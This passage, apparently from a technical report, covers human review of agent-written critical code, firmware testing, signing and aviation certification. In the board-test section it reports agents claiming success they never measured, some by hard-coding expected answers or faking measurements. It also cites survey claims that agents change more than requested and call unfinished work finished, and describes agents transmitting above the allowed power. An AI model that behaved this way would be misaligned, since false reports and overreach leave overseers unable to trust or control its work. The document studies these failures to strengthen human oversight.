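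The reviewing agents couldn't see the writing agent's conversation, but they came from the same model family. The operator could also ask models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about difficult decisions, and each answered without seeing the others' replies. Using several companies' models probably reduces shared mistakes, though the study didn't measure this.

AI reviewers have found serious faults. Claude's fuzzing campaign exposed the overflow in Lean's runtime, and Trail of Bits was using GPT-5.6 for code review when it found the disagreement behind the false proof. In both cases anyone could run a short example and see the fault. An agent's report that it found nothing can't be checked this way, and Anthropic's reviewers missed about two thirds of the past bugs in its retrospective analysis. A finding with a working example therefore deserves much more trust than an approval from the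 same agent.

### How much reading this can replace

For a function with a precise standard, a checked proof is better evidence than a careful reading. Few people would notice that `>> 8` should be `>> 16`, whereas the proof checker's kernel checks every step the same way. A reviewer of the verified parts of SymCrypt can concentrate on the main theorems, the list of trusted assumptions and the 2,827 lines of core specification, which is about a sixth as long as the Rust code. For the tag comparison, a reviewer needs to read a one-sentence specification saying that the function returns true exactly when the tags match, and then insist on a timing test of the compiled program.

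The saving is much smaller for the code around such functions. The archive reader, the message counter and the platform-specific pieces were outside the proofs. People still have to read code like this or write specifications for it. A specification of the door lock's whole update procedure might be as long as the program, and no standards body will have written it. Tests and second implementations can help a reader find the places that matter, but they don't justify skipping the rest of a critical change.

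Reviewers also have to read the settings that control the checks. For the signing library, the server should refuse a release if a proof was skipped, a test returned no result or an assumption was added without a named person's approval. An engineer can confirm in an afternoon that the server refuses such releases by deleting one proof and switching off one test.

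## Expert review: what a reader can catch and how much can be read

Tests and proofs check code against requirements that a person has written down. For critical code, noticing unwritten requirements is mostly a job for an expert reader. Agents write code faster than experts can read it, so it matters how experts spend their time.

### The order of a review

Suppose the door-lock company adds guest codes, so that a host can give a visitor six digits that open the door during a stay. The agent's change includes this function:

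```
1  bool guest_ok(const guest *g, const uint8_t *typed, uint32_t now) {
2      if (now < g->start || now > g->end) return false;
3      return equal_ct(typed, g->code, 6);
4  }
```

Line 2 checks the time, and line 3 compares the digits in constant time. Both lines are correct, so a reviewer who begins here will find nothing wrong. Because the faults are elsewhere, it is better to take three other steps before reading the code.

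The reviewer writes down what the change is for and who might abuse it (the *threat model*) before looking at the code or the agent's explanation. Guest codes for a keypad lock, for example, have to work during the stay and at no other time. A former guest may come back and try an old code, and a stranger may guess codes at the keypad. A stranger who tries one of the million six-digit codes every second for three days makes 259,200 guesses and has a 26% chance of getting in, so the lock has to limit wrong guesses.

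The specification comes second. If a code is specified to work "until checkout", the reviewer asks when checkout is and what happens if the host cancels the booking. Often the only specification is a one-line request, so the agent has already answered these questions itself, and someone with authority over the product needs to confirm the answers.

The interfaces come third, and they involve code that the diff doesn't show. The lock's clock counts seconds in universal time. If the booking website sends checkout times in local time, an entry code in Paris that should expire at 11:00 in July will work until 13:00. Each program is correct by its own convention, so the reviewer can find this fault only by opening the website's code, which the agent didn't touch.

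The reviewer then reads the change itself, including any part that the request doesn't explain. Agents often do more than they were asked to do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 51% said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested.

After that the reviewer goes back to the notes and looks for the line that meets each requirement.

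| Requirement | Line | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the code before and after the stay | 2 | Yes |
| Reveal nothing through timing | 3 | No |
| Stop working when the host cancels | None | No |
| Limit wrong guesses | None | No |

The two rows without a line number describe the serious problems, and neither problem is visible in the diff. The limit on guesses may exist in the keypad's own code, so the reviewer has to check that code too. Omissions like these seem to be common. In the same survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

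When a program omits a requirement, its tests usually omit it too, so the reviewer can ask for a test that cancels a booking and then tries the code. That test should fail on the current version, which would confirm that it can detect the fault.

Questions to the submitter come last, because by then the reviewer knows which ones the code can't answer.

This procedure takes longer than reading the diff, but the reviewer writes the notes first because it's hard to think of a missing check while looking at a tidy function and a confident description of it. Bun's reviewing agents likewise saw each change without the writer's reasoning. When Wu and colleagues asked developers how they review agent-written code, 63% said they compared it with the requirements and 56% said they inspected the diff.

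### LLVM's rule about answering questions

LLVM develops compilers, so a mistake in its code can cause errors in the programs that other people compile. Its policy lets contributors use any tools they like, provided they read and review everything a model generated before they ask anyone else to look at it. They count as the authors, are fully accountable for the work, and should be able to answer questions about it during review. The policy strongly recommends that they write the description of the change themselves, using tools only for translation or copy-editing.

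The text was still a draft on 13 January 2026. That day, Kleckner postponed a suggested addition because the project's council had already responded well to the wording (Kleckner, 2026, *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*).

LLVM's main concern is reviewers' time. Under its "golden rule", the project has to gain more from a change than reviewers lose in time by examining it. LLVM calls contributions that fail this test "extractive", because maintainers end up doing design and review work for the sender. A maintainer who suspects that a contribution is extractive can paste in a standard reply asking for more justification and add a label that warns other reviewers. If the contributor doesn't improve the change, moderators can lock the discussion.

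The policy also forbids agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and review tools that post comments no person has checked. It makes one exception, for a bot that maintains some build files. Its example of a welcome contribution is a change that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations. A proof like that greatly reduces how much a reviewer has to read.

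LLVM doesn't say how to test whether a contributor understands the code, so reviewers have to work this out for themselves. Asking what a function does is not much use, because the agent's description already contains the answer. A prediction is harder to copy. Take the bootloader change from earlier, in which an agent rewrote the version check:

```
if (new_version + 1 < installed_version) reject();
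```

The reviewer could ask what happens when a lock running version 7 receives version 6. A submitter who follows the code will work out that 6 + 1 is not less than 7, so the lock accepts it. The reviewer then asks what happens if the same lock, now running version 6, receives version 5. It accepts that too, and by now the submitter has probably seen the fault. It also helps to ask about choices the diff doesn't show, such as which approach the submitter rejected and why.

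Submitters can paste each question into a model and send back the reply. Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations and gave LLVM the highest score for human oversight. They describe LLVM as requiring contributors to answer without referring back to the AI, but the policy says only that passing maintainers' feedback to a model "doesn't help anyone grow". Someone who asks an agent to explain a detail and checks the explanation before replying has not clearly broken the rule, and reviewers may accept this for an ordinary change.

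For critical code, it is harder for a submitter to fake understanding on a short call with the diff on screen than in written comments. A wrong prediction about the code is much better evidence of a problem than slow or clumsy answers, which prove little because the submitter may be nervous or working in a second language.

Good answers show that the submitter understands the code, but not that the code is complete. An expert can know a requirement thoroughly and still submit a program that doesn't meet it.

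### What the reviewers of Cloudflare's library missed

In 2025 Cloudflare published a library for OAuth, a standard that lets one app use your account on another service. Claude wrote most of the library. Cloudflare says in the documentation that its engineers thoroughly reviewed the output and that security experts checked every line against the relevant RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. Cloudflare also invites readers to look at the commit history, where the messages include many of the prompts.

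Those messages show an expert catching serious mistakes. The library stores some data about each user in encrypted form, and only someone with a valid token (a long random string that works as a temporary password) should be able to decrypt it. Claude protected the encryption key with a fingerprint of the token, but the database already stored the same fingerprint as the token's identifier:

```
token_id     = sha256(token)    // stored in the database
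wrapping_key = sha256(token)    // the same value
```

Anyone who stole the database could therefore have decrypted the data. Kenton Varda, the engineer who started the project, noticed this and told Claude to compute the two values differently. Claude then chose a deliberately slow function meant for weak passwords. Varda pointed out that long random tokens don't need it and asked for a faster one. In another commit he had Claude remove a "backup" copy of an encryption key, which would also have defeated the encryption. Claude kept getting another correction wrong, so a person wrote it by hand, according to a commit message quoted on Hacker News by infinitebattery.

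Code with either of the key mistakes would have passed every test of ordinary use. A reader with no experience in cryptography would probably have missed the mistakes too.

The review missed other faults. To see the most important one, it helps to follow an OAuth login:

1. An app sends the user's browser to the server and names a *redirect address*, where the browser should go afterwards.
2. The user agrees, or the server agrees automatically because the user has approved this app before.
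3. The server sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived code attached.
4. The app exchanges the code for a token.

Each app registers its permitted redirect addresses in advance, and the server must check the address against that list in step 1 and again in step 4. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), the library made only the second check, and the first is much more important. An attacker could lure a user to a malicious website, which would start a login for an app the user already trusted but give the attacker's own address. If the server approved the login automatically, it sent the code to the attacker before the check in step 4, and the attacker could then potentially impersonate the user.

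A second advisory, published the same day, 1 May 2025, concerns PKCE, a protection against stolen codes. The app generates a random secret, sends a fingerprint of it in step 1 and must send the secret itself in step 4, so a thief who has only the code cannot use it. GitHub Advisory Database's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) reports that an attacker could make the library skip this check. A common mistake of this kind is to run the check only if the other side sends a secret, which lets an attacker avoid it by sending none.

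Both advisories rate the faults as medium severity, and version 0.0.5 fixed them. That version's documentation still said experts had checked every line.

They may well have done so. But a reviewer who checked each line of code against the standard would never have found the missing check on the redirect address, because no line corresponded to it. A reviewer can find it easily by taking each "must" in the standard and looking for the line that carries it out, as with the table for the guest codes. The same list of requirements can supply the tests. The library's early tests mostly covered basic functions. Miggo, a security company, reports that the fix added both the missing check and a test that a login with an invalid redirect address fails.

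A missing line doesn't explain everything, though. From early on, the code that generated random identifiers slightly favoured some characters. The usual form of this mistake takes a random byte, which has 256 possible values, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 62, the number of letters and digits. Since

$$256 = 4 \times 62 + 8,$$

eight of the characters come up five times in 256 and the other 54 only four times. The tokens were still far too long to guess, so the fault was harmless in practice. But it was on a line that reviewers could read, and it is a well-known mistake.

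Outside experts have been harsher about the library than its users have been. Ory, which sells competing identity software, claims in *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* that Cloudflare's reviewers let fundamental design flaws through, although it counts those reviewers among the best in the industry. Such reports also need checking. The library's public source code, for example, contains a fixed key that looks alarming but doesn't have to be secret, because the protection comes from the token that the program combines with it.

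It is hard to show that AI authorship mattered, because nobody wrote a second version by hand for comparison. The advisory about redirect addresses doesn't mention AI. In it, the library's author says that he knew the requirement well, thought about it a lot during the design and then somehow forgot to make sure that the check was in the code. The advisory also calls this a well-known, basic mistake, so people evidently make it without a model's help. But an engineer who types the login procedure by hand has to think about step 1 and may then remember the check. The case does show that a model and several experts can all miss a requirement that each of them could have stated.

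The library was also "a pretty ideal use case", its author says in a comment quoted by Willison (2025), because it implements a well-known standard with a clear specification on a well-known platform. It took him a few days, and he estimates that writing it by hand would have taken weeks or even months. Most firmware has no public standard that a reviewer could check it against.

### How much developers manage to review

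In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 140 of the 202 developers who answered the question said line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. Yet 105 of 202 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents produced, so at least 42 people must have given both answers. They may manage this only by limiting how much code their agents write, or they may count a review as careful without reading every line.

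The difficulties respondents reported help explain this. Of those surveyed, 55% found it hard to review changes that were large or spanned many files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, even though most respondents said that agents had reduced their overall workload.

Reading the code also doesn't show what the agent did while writing it. An agent may ask permission to run a command or open a password file, and neither action necessarily appears in the diff. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems did this more often than the others for six of the seven kinds of action. Only a fifth of all respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents did.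 For critical code, a reviewer should at least be able to see which commands the agent ran.

These are the developers' own accounts of their habits. Wu and colleagues recruited them in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, so the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The researchers discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

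*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed GitHub projects that use coding agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written pull requests, which was about 14%. People seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work without reviewing it.

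That trend is encouraging but fragile. A recorded review may have taken an hour or ten seconds, and agents' pull requests still attracted less discussion per line and merged several times faster. The developer who had prompted the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of them, compared with 21.5% for human-written pull requests. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. For critical code, that developer should not count, because whoever prompted the agent is not independent. Agarwal and colleagues also cite another study, which found that reviewers became less attentive to agents' work over time.

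None of these figures measure how many faults reviewers catch. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. That is a good reason to have someone else review the code, though the experiment doesn't measure how well reviewers do.

A company can measure how many faults its reviewers catch by planting some, as mutation testing does for tests. An engineer copies real changes, introduces one known fault into each copy and sends the copies for review with merging blocked. Some of the faults should be omissions, such as a deleted check on a redirect address. If the reviewers catch 14 of 20 faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%, so comparing two teams would take many more trials. Even 20 trials would show whether the reviewers catch most wrong lines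 but hardly any missing ones.

### Who reads the code at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google have responded differently to the shortage of readers. Anthropic's Claude Code team leaves most of the reading to agents and reserves human reviewers for the riskier changes.

Google spread the review of its identifier migrations across many people. Three developers inspected every change that the model had helped to write, and then the owners of the affected code reviewed it. There were 595 changes and 306 reviewers, or about two changes per reviewer over a year if each change had one reviewer. The load was light, and each owner knew the code. Google could spread the work this way because the changes touched the code of 149 teams. If all 595 had been in one cryptographic library, they would have gone to the same few people.

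### A reading budget for four experts

The following numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how a small team could plan its reviews. A company has four experts who can review critical code. Each reads 250 lines an hour and can do this with full attention for two hours a day:

$$4 \times 250 \times 2 = 2{,}000 \text{ lines a day}$$

If the company's agents produce 3,000 lines a day, the unread backlog grows by 1,000 lines a day. After 20 working days it reaches 20,000 lines, which would take the four experts ten days to clear if the agents stopped writing.

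If 40% of the code is critical, the experts have 1,200 lines a day to review, which fits into the budget and leaves 800 lines' worth of time for corrections, questions and tests. The plan depends on the company's rules for selecting critical changes, because none of the four experts will see a dangerous compiler flag if it ends up in the other 60%.

The margin is also smaller than it looks. If two experts must read every critical line independently, they need to cover 2,400 lines a day, which already exceeds the review budget. With one reader per line, the budget is used up once the agents write 5,000 lines a day. The team would reach that limit if its agents sped up by two thirds, even if nobody decided to review less.

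A large rewrite can take far longer to read than to produce. At 250 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,142 hours, or 268 eight-hour days, to read the 535,496 lines of Zig that Claude translated for Bun. The port itself took 11 days. It added more than a million lines, which would take over 4,000 hours to read. Even Cloudflare's library, at about 5,000 lines with its tests and documentation, would take one expert 20 hours. At two hours a day, that is ten working days, about twice as long as Varda needed to produce it with Claude.

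Smaller changes help, and LLVM recommends them to contributors whose work takes too long to review. An agent can often split a change so that the critical part is a few dozen lines and the rest is routine. Precise specifications and proofs can remove some functions from the review queue. If the queue still grows, the company has to give its agents less critical work or train more reviewers, which takes years in a field like cryptography.

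A manager can check whether the experts are keeping to the budget by comparing the lines they approved with the hours they spent. If four experts each review for two hours in a day and together approve 3,000 lines, they either averaged 375 lines an hour each or skipped some.

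## Firmware: hardware tests, signing and staged release

Time set aside for reading code helps only with faults that a reader can see. Firmware's behavior depends partly on the chip that runs it and the surrounding circuit, neither of which appears in the diff.

### What the source code leaves out

Firmware controls hardware through *registers*, which look like variables in the code but connect to circuits. Merely reading a register can change it. Suppose the door lock's motor has a status register that resets to zero whenever the program reads it, and a coding agent tidies the code by removing a variable:

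```
uint32_t s = MOTOR_STATUS;                       /* before */
if (s & JAMMED)     stop_motor();
if (s & OVERHEATED) stop_motor();

if (MOTOR_STATUS & JAMMED)     stop_motor();     /* after */
if (MOTOR_STATUS & OVERHEATED) stop_motor();
```

The check for a jam resets the register, so the next line doesn't detect that the motor has overheated. Both versions would do the same thing if the register were an ordinary variable. The reset is described in the chip's manual but not in the program.

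Chips have bugs too, and manufacturers publish the known ones as *errata*. *ISAAC* (2025), a paper on testing processors, reports that Intel and AMD have disclosed over 2,600. Programmers often work around an erratum with code that looks useless, such as writing the same value twice, and an agent asked to remove redundant code may delete the workaround. Individual chips can also have manufacturing defects. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes defects that factory tests miss, so the same program can work on one device and fail on another.

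Timing faults are just as hard to see. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a timer that is off by half a percent. The program compiles and runs without an error, but the radio receiver rejects its packets.

Power loss matters because a program usually has to erase a whole block of flash memory before it can rewrite part of it. The erase and the write may be neighbouring lines in the source code, but if the battery dies between them, the lock loses both the old settings and the new ones.

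One product name can cover several board revisions. If the factory swapped two motor wires on revision C, the command that locks the door on revision B will unlock it on revision C.

Engineers can write much of this down for an agent. They still need tests to find out what they forgot.

### Simulation

An *emulator* imitates a chip closely enough to run the firmware file that would go onto the real device. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) connected emulators of four chips to simulated sensors, displays, circuits and wireless networks, and tested eight models on 598 programming tasks with three levels of feedback.

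| Feedback to the agent | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| Compiler errors only | 79.9% |
| Also the text the running program prints | 80.8% |
| Also control of sensors and buttons, and a view of the hardware's state | 89.1% |

When agents saw only compiler errors, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but about a fifth of those failed. Showing agents the printed output barely helped, because they broke almost as many working programs as they repaired. In one task, for example, the firmware had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light, but the agent set the wrong bit and the sensor never switched. The program kept printing an ultraviolet reading of zero, which is normal indoors, so the agent had no reason to doubt it. An agent that could set the simulated ultraviolet light to 1,500 saw the reading stay at zero and found the bug.

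Even with full control, 501 programs failed for reasons other than the test setup. In 43% of these cases, the agent overlooked a bug that was visible in its own simulator output, and in another 35% it tried only normal inputs. A reviewer could catch many of these faults without hardware by reading the output and asking which inputs the agent tried.

The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of the tasks. That score warrants some caution because the same model helped build the simulated components and the tasks. However, another company's model reviewed them, and people checked the results at several points.

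To check the simulator, Zhao and colleagues ran 60 of the programs on real boards. All 30 that had passed in simulation worked, though by the calculation used earlier for clean deployments, 30 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Of the 30 that had failed in simulation, 29 failed in the same way on the boards. The other program read only two of a compass chip's three directions. According to the datasheet, the chip then holds its old reading, so the compass froze in the simulator. The board had a clone of the chip that doesn't do this, so the faulty program appeared to work. A company that tested only on boards with the clone would ship the bug to customers whose devices have the original.

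Researchers often test only in simulation because it costs less than using real hardware. *EmbedAgent* (2025) gives this as a reason, while García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, chose a simulator so that others could reproduce their results. Those are good reasons for a benchmark, but a release needs further testing. *DS2Agent* (2026), which describes a system that builds drivers from datasheets, requires physical tests for any claim about physical behaviour or calibration.

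### Tests on real boards

In *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 42 tasks on each of three boards. The model had to write each program in one go, without seeing any errors. On some attempts it received short notes about the hardware, written by a model or by human experts. The researchers ran every program on a physical board while a person watched, which took about 100 hours.

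| Board and programming framework | Correct first time, no notes | With a model's notes | With experts' notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATmega2560, Arduino | 37 of 42 | 39 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
| ESP32-S3, ESP-IDF | 26 of 42 | 26 of 42 | 40 of 42 |
| nRF52840, Zephyr | 24 of 42 | 19 of 42 | 39 of 42 |

Of the 39 programs that failed without notes, 11 did not compile and 28 compiled but misbehaved on the board. The experts' notes helped a lot, though probably less than the table suggests, because the experts had seen how the model failed on these same tasks before writing them. The notes that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote from memory made results worse on the Zephyr board.

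The model failed two tasks even with the experts' notes and five attempts. In one, a clock module that needs 5 volts made a 3.3-volt board unstable, which no program can fix. The other involved a rotary knob, and manufacturers disagree about which way is clockwise, so someone has to look at the part.

Shah and colleagues used newer models and a harder problem, in which agents had to set up radio links. In the hardest task, a low-power tag had to send packets that an ordinary commercial receiver would accept. Six models tried each of four tasks once in a normal coding agent with the hardware attached and once through LoopHIL, which adds ready-made tools, measuring instruments and expert notes. They completed 13 of 24 runs in the normal agent and 19 of 24 with LoopHIL. On the hardest task, one model succeeded in the normal agent and five succeeded with LoopHIL. Since the hardware was attached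 both times, the gain came from the tools and notes. Each model tried each task only once per setup, so a difference of a single task means little.

In seven of the 11 failed runs without LoopHIL, the agent reported a success that it had not measured. Some programs had the expected answer written into them, and others generated the "measurement" in software. LoopHIL reduced these false reports to four. All of them came from the two smallest models, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed every task with and without LoopHIL. An independent check of the hardware exposed the false reports, so a company should have the test rig write the results file and prevent the agent from editing it.

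Agents without LoopHIL also transmitted at up to 19 decibels above the requested power, or about 80 times the requested level. LoopHIL prevents this with a limit in its code. A test rig that lets an agent drive a motor or charge a battery needs similar limits.

In a later variation, the hardest task also required lower power consumption, and only one of the six models completed it with LoopHIL. The extra work used up time, and each power saving could shift the tag's timing. LoopHIL's own checks allowed more timing error than the commercial receiver, so they could pass a tag that the receiver ignored. The lock's test rig should therefore include the phones customers own as well as a laboratory radio.

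### Interrupted updates and recovery

A firmware update can disable a working lock. The usual protection is to keep two copies of the firmware. *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) describes how Android phones do this. The phone runs from slot A while it writes the new version to slot B. It verifies slot B, marks it as active and restarts. The phone marks slot B as successful only after the new version has started and passed some final checks. If the power fails while the phone is writing to slot B, slot A is still intact. The survey *Firmware over-the-air programming techniques for IoT networks* (2020) lists the same ability to return to the previous version among the features of update services for small devices.

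The test for this is to cut the power during an update and see whether the lock starts. It is better to have the firmware signal when it begins recording which slot is active, and to cut the power then, because random cuts are likely to miss that write. If an update takes two minutes and the write takes 10 milliseconds, a random cut has a 1 in 12,000 chance of hitting the write, and 1,000 random cuts have only an 8% chance of hitting it at least once.

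Recovery needs its own tests, using firmware that is broken on purpose. One version should crash at once, to show that the lock goes back to the old slot. Another should start normally but fail to connect to the network. If the lock marks that version as successful, it will keep running it and, without a connection, never download a fix. New firmware should therefore mark itself successful only after it has reached the update server. An agent could easily move the code that does this to the start of the program, perhaps to stop a slow test from timing out, and every ordinary update would still work.

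If neither slot starts, a small recovery program can accept new firmware over a cable. It should sit in memory that updates can't overwrite.

### Secure boot and rollback protection

*Secure boot* means that each program checks the next one's signature before running it. The factory fixes the first program in the chip, along with a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key. This program checks the bootloader, which then checks the main firmware. Without the manufacturer's private key, no one can produce firmware that the device will run.

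They can, however, install old firmware, because its signature is still genuine. *Rollback protection* stops this with a number in the lock, the lowest version it will still run. The chip allows this number to go up but never down, often by burning tiny fuses. The bootloader makes a comparison at every start:

```
if (image_version < minimum_version) refuse();
```

Once version 8 is known to work, the lock raises the minimum version to 8. An agent can make this check too loose or too strict. The earlier change, for the customer who wanted failed updates to fall back, loosened it by adding 1 to the version. Another agent, asked to ensure the lock accepts "only newer firmware", might make it too strict by changing `<` to `<=`.

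| Firmware, with the minimum at 8 | Correct check | With `+ 1` | With `<=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7, with a known flaw | Refuses | Starts | Refuses |
| Version 8, installed now | Starts | Starts | Refuses |
| Version 9 | Starts | Starts | Starts |

The `+ 1` lets a thief bring back the flaw in version 7. The thief can no longer go on to version 6, because the lock now compares against a minimum that stays at 8 rather than against the installed version.

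Using `<=` is worse for the customer. During the update the minimum is still 7, so version 8 starts, passes its checks and raises the minimum to 8. The lock then works until its next restart, perhaps when somebody changes the battery months later, when it rejects both version 8 and the version 7 in the other slot. An update test that ends after the first successful start will miss this fault.

The order of steps also matters. An agent might move the line that raises the minimum version so that it runs before version 8 has been shown to work. If version 8 is faulty, the device can't fall back to an earlier version, even though the version comparison is correct.

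A test of this code should try all three rows of the table and restart the lock at least twice after each update. It needs boards with rollback protection switched on. Each such test permanently burns some of a board's fuses, so engineers are tempted to leave the protection off.

### Who holds the signing key

Customers' locks run only signed firmware, so a merged change can't harm them until somebody signs it. The company can't recall a signed file. It can raise the minimum version in a later update, but only on locks that install that update.

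It seems best to give the signing key to someone who is responsible for the product's security and who neither wrote the changes nor prompted the coding agent. The key belongs in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key, and a second person should have to confirm each use. Neither the coding agent nor the build server should be able to request a signature on its own. They can use a separate development key that only laboratory boards accept.

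The signer doesn't need to read the code, but should have seen at least:

- the fingerprint of the file the test rig ran, which must match the fingerprint of the file to be signed;
- the results for every board revision still in use, including tests that returned no result;
- the results of the power-cut and recovery tests;
- the human approvals for the critical changes;
- the new minimum version, because no one can lower it afterwards.

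Checking the fingerprint takes a minute and prevents someone from signing an untested file. That mistake is easy to make, because an agent may fix one last warning after the board tests, and the server then builds a new file that no board has run. After signing, somebody should install the file on an ordinary lock from the warehouse. Laboratory boards accept the development key, so testing on them can't show whether the real signature works.

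### Releasing in stages

A laboratory has perhaps 20 locks, and customers have hundreds of thousands. In a *staged release* the company updates a small group first, waits, and continues only if nothing has gone wrong. If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of locks, it appears at least once among $n$ randomly chosen locks with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a first group of 3,000:

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.9999^{3000} \approx 26\%$$

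So the group will very probably reveal a fault that affects 1 lock in 1,000, but it will miss a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 about three times out of four. Revealing the rarer fault with 95% probability takes about 30,000 locks. If the company has sold 500,000 locks and misses that fault, about 50 customers will have a broken lock. Before choosing the size of the group, a person has to decide whether that is acceptable, given what a broken lock does.

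The calculation assumes that the locks are chosen at random, but companies often start with volunteers. Suppose 2% of the locks have an old board revision and the update breaks one in 20 of those, which is still 1 in 1,000 overall. Volunteers tend to own new products, and if none of the 3,000 locks has the old revision, the chance of finding the fault is zero. The company should choose the group at random or include every revision in it.

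The company also has to wait long enough between stages. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds returns to zero after 49.7 days, so a fault in handling that moment won't appear in a one-week stage. The `<=` mistake won't appear either, unless the company makes the locks in the first group restart.

A fault can also go unnoticed because a dead lock sends no error report, so the company must count the locks that have stopped reporting. Some stop every week anyway because of flat batteries. If three in 3,000 normally stop each week, a fault in 1 lock per 1,000 raises the expected number to six, but six or more will stop by chance in about 8% of ordinary weeks. It helps to compare the group with another 3,000 locks that haven't had the update, and to collect a few of the dead locks and open them.

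### The AI rules of firmware projects

Device makers rarely write all their firmware themselves, so part of the checking depends on what open-source projects ask of contributors. The coreboot project, which makes firmware that starts laptops and servers, has the most detailed rules. The person named in the Signed-off-by line is responsible for the whole commit, as in the Linux kernel. Contributors must fully understand any AI-generated code they submit and include the tag `AI-generated` in the commit message. coreboot's *Contributing* page adds that the submitter is responsible for having the necessary rights, including when an AI tool was involved.

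The project also has rules for AI reviewers. A person may post an agent's comments on a patch after checking each one, and must begin each with `[AI-generated]`. An AI may never set the "+2" that approves a patch, trigger its submission or reply to a human's comment. Whoever gives a +2 shares responsibility for the patch and has to help fix the problem if it breaks something. Authors may not approve their own patches, unless two people wrote a patch together and each approves the other's work.

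Trusted Firmware's *AI Policy* (2025) covers projects that include start-up code for Arm chips. It allows AI-assisted work and deals mainly with licences. Since June 2026 it has recommended an Assisted-by line in the format that the Linux kernel introduced.

Other projects were still deciding on their AI policies in April and May 2026. In April, Mehrtens (2026) wrote in *Policy for AI Coding Assistants* that he thought OpenWrt, which makes firmware for routers, had no AI policy. He proposed that contributors should understand the code, take full responsibility for it and mention the tool. In May, Tom Rini of the bootloader project U-Boot wrote in the mailing list's *AI-assisted review* thread that a policy was on the project's leadership committee's to-do list.

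coreboot recommends that contributors test each patch and say how they tested it, for example by "building and booting" a particular board. They may instead state that a patch is untested, although reviewers might then ask for a test. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that anyone has run the code on its board, let alone tested what happens when power fails during an update.

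## Approval in certified aviation, automotive and medical software

The coreboot project accepts untested patches as long as the contributor says they are untested. But a company that makes flight controls, brakes or insulin pumps has to show an authority, a customer or an assessor what its code is for, who checked it and what they found. These duties are older than coding agents and apply to all the code in the product, including code an agent wrote.

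### AI in the product and AI that writes its code

Suppose one insulin pump contains a neural network that predicts blood sugar, and another contains ordinary C code that Claude wrote. The second pump has no AI in it. Its program follows fixed instructions, and engineers can read, trace and test it just as they would code written by a person.

Most new rules on AI in certified products cover AI that runs inside the product, rather than AI that wrote its code. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed rules for AI-based aviation systems in November 2025 and left generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows AI-based tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January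 2025 on medical devices that contain AI. A company that wants to know how to approve C code written by Claude will find more of the answer in standards that predate coding agents.

### Requirements, code and tests under DO-178C

DO-178C, published in 2011, describes a way of developing aircraft software that the US and European authorities accept as meeting their rules. Engineers first work out how bad a software failure could be, then assign the software a level based on that severity.

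| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
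| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No coverage rule |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No coverage rule |

An *objective* is something the company must show, for example that the source code matches the detailed requirements. If an objective must be met "with independence", someone other than the developer must check it. Instruction 8430.01 does not specify whether the checker must be someone other than the developer. Moving from Level C to Level B adds seven objectives and raises the number that require independence by 13.

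The company must also keep links in both directions between the aircraft's requirements, the software's requirements, the code and the tests. For example, a thrust reverser turns an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. A simplified requirement is that it may open only if the pilot has pulled the lever and the wheels are either carrying weight or spinning. An engineer must be able to trace this requirement to its code and tests, and trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

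These links help engineers find two common faults in agents' work: requirements the agent didn't implement and code it added without a requirement. Engineers also write tests from the requirements and measure which code those tests reach. If the agent added a maintenance override that nobody asked for, no test will reach it. The engineers then have to remove the override or write and justify a requirement for it.

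An agent can easily defeat this check accidentally. If someone asks it to raise coverage to 100%, it can read the override and write a test for it, which closes the gap. Writing the requirements from the finished code has a similar effect. *AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop of ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists this among the valuable uses of AI, and it can be valuable for old code whose documents are missing. But a person who knows how the aircraft should behave then has to confirm each requirement, or the code's mistakes will become requirements too.

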